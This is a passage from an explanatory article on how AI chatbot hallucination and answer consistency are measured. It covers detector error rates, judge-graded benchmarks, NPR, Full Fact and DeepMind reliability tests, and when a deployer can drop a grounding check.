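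If a detector catches 60% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, a model with 10% bad summaries would appear to have 7.8%. A model with 1% would appear to have 2.6%, and about three-quarters of its flagged summaries would be fine. A tenfold improvement would therefore look like a threefold one, and a perfect model would still score 2%. Small differences near the top of such a leaderboard may depend more on how often each model's style triggers false alarms than on how closely it keeps to the text.

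FACTS Grounding uses three judges from different companies, which should help with errors peculiar to one judge but helps less with errors they share. The judges date from 2024, and it isn't clear that they can catch the subtler mistakes of models released two years later.

Some newer tests do at least penalize unsupported claims. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey that checks each piece of work against the task's source documents. A memo with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. Here too, three judge models do the grading. Developers who compete on such tests have a reason to train for faithfulness that they lacked when most benchmarks counted only right answers.

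### Chatbots in public use

Tests of finished products avoid some of these problems because people can compare the answers with known facts. NPR reported two such tests in 2026, and their results support different conclusions.

In August, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. An imperfect chatbot can still be better than what people would otherwise use.

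In the second test, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, working for a non-profit, asked seven AI products real voters' questions about the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

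Results depended more on the product than on the question. ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated information one time in ten, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and Claude one in three. Claude's result is striking because an Anthropic model leads AA-Omniscience, though the Claude product in the voting study may have run on a different one. Election deadlines, like a shop's returns limit, are local and change over time. An old page about them looks just like a current one, so a model that knows much more than its predecessor can still get them wrong.

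### The same question asked again

A model that can answer a question correctly may not do so every time. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of this with 544 easy prompts.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups its prompts into families of four close variants. One prompt, which a person needs no expertise to answer, shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

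The top five models answer 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they have to be right on repeated attempts and on every variant in a family of prompts, they succeed on 80.5% to 92.4% of families. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, failing about one family in 13, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

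Kelly and colleagues kept an opening question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved images, which a text-only support assistant never has to interpret. But deployers don't always use the best models, so a support assistant may do worse than these results suggest. In a comparison of 12 models, including some cheaper, faster ones, the least consistent passed only 18.6% of families, although every model could solve nearly all of them at least once.

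Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for the same problem over a longer period. It asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the answers to 22 of them. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot clearly failed to give consistent answers, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also presented old information as current, and dropped qualifiers by giving rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

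An assistant's answers can change from day to day because the model picks its words partly at random, a search returns different pages, or the company has updated the product. A deployer who tests the assistant only once, before launch, will miss these changes, but rerunning a fixed set of questions every day would reveal them.

After an earlier trial by Full Fact in August 2026, companies objected that tests of older models through developer access don't reflect what consumers see. That objection is fair for consumer chatbots, but the furniture shop pays for developer access and may keep an older model for months to avoid retesting everything.

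Britain's Open Data Institute found a similar pattern in its 2026 benchmark of questions about public services. The models were generally accurate, but their results varied a great deal, with a long tail of wrong answers. Elena Simperl, the institute's research director, still recommends grounding current models' answers in authoritative sources such as the government's website.

### One per cent of a million answers

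A 1% failure rate would be excellent on most of these tests, but it still means 10,000 failures in a million answers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion people using AI Overviews each month. If each of them read one overview a month and 1% were wrong, there would be 25 million wrong answers a month. At the same rate, a shop with 300 chats a day would have three failures a day, which its staff could plausibly find and correct.

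Better models also change how useful a grounding check is. The table shows the results of applying the detector from the earlier example, with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, to a million drafts.

| Bad drafts | Bad answers caught | Bad answers released | Good answers blocked | Good answers blocked per bad one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 95,000 | 2.4 |
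| 1% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 99,000 | 12.4 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 99,900 | 125 |

As the model improves, the grounding check catches fewer errors and wrongly blocks slightly more correct answers. At some point a deployer will want to raise the threshold for blocking, or run the check only on topics where errors are expensive.

The table also shows roughly how much better a model must be to do without the check. With the check, a model with 5% bad drafts releases 10,000 bad answers and has 95,000 good ones blocked. A model with 1% bad drafts releases the same number of bad answers without the check, and none of its good ones are blocked. So a model has to make 80% fewer errors to replace a detector with 80% recall, but only 27% fewer to replace one with 27% recall, like Vectara's on RAGTruth++.

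OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra hallucinated three to five times less than its predecessor. If that ratio held for answers based on a shop's documents, upgrading would prevent about as many hallucinations as a fairly good detector would catch. Nobody has shown that it does, and a deployer can find out only by labelling a sample of the new model's answers before switching off the grounding check.
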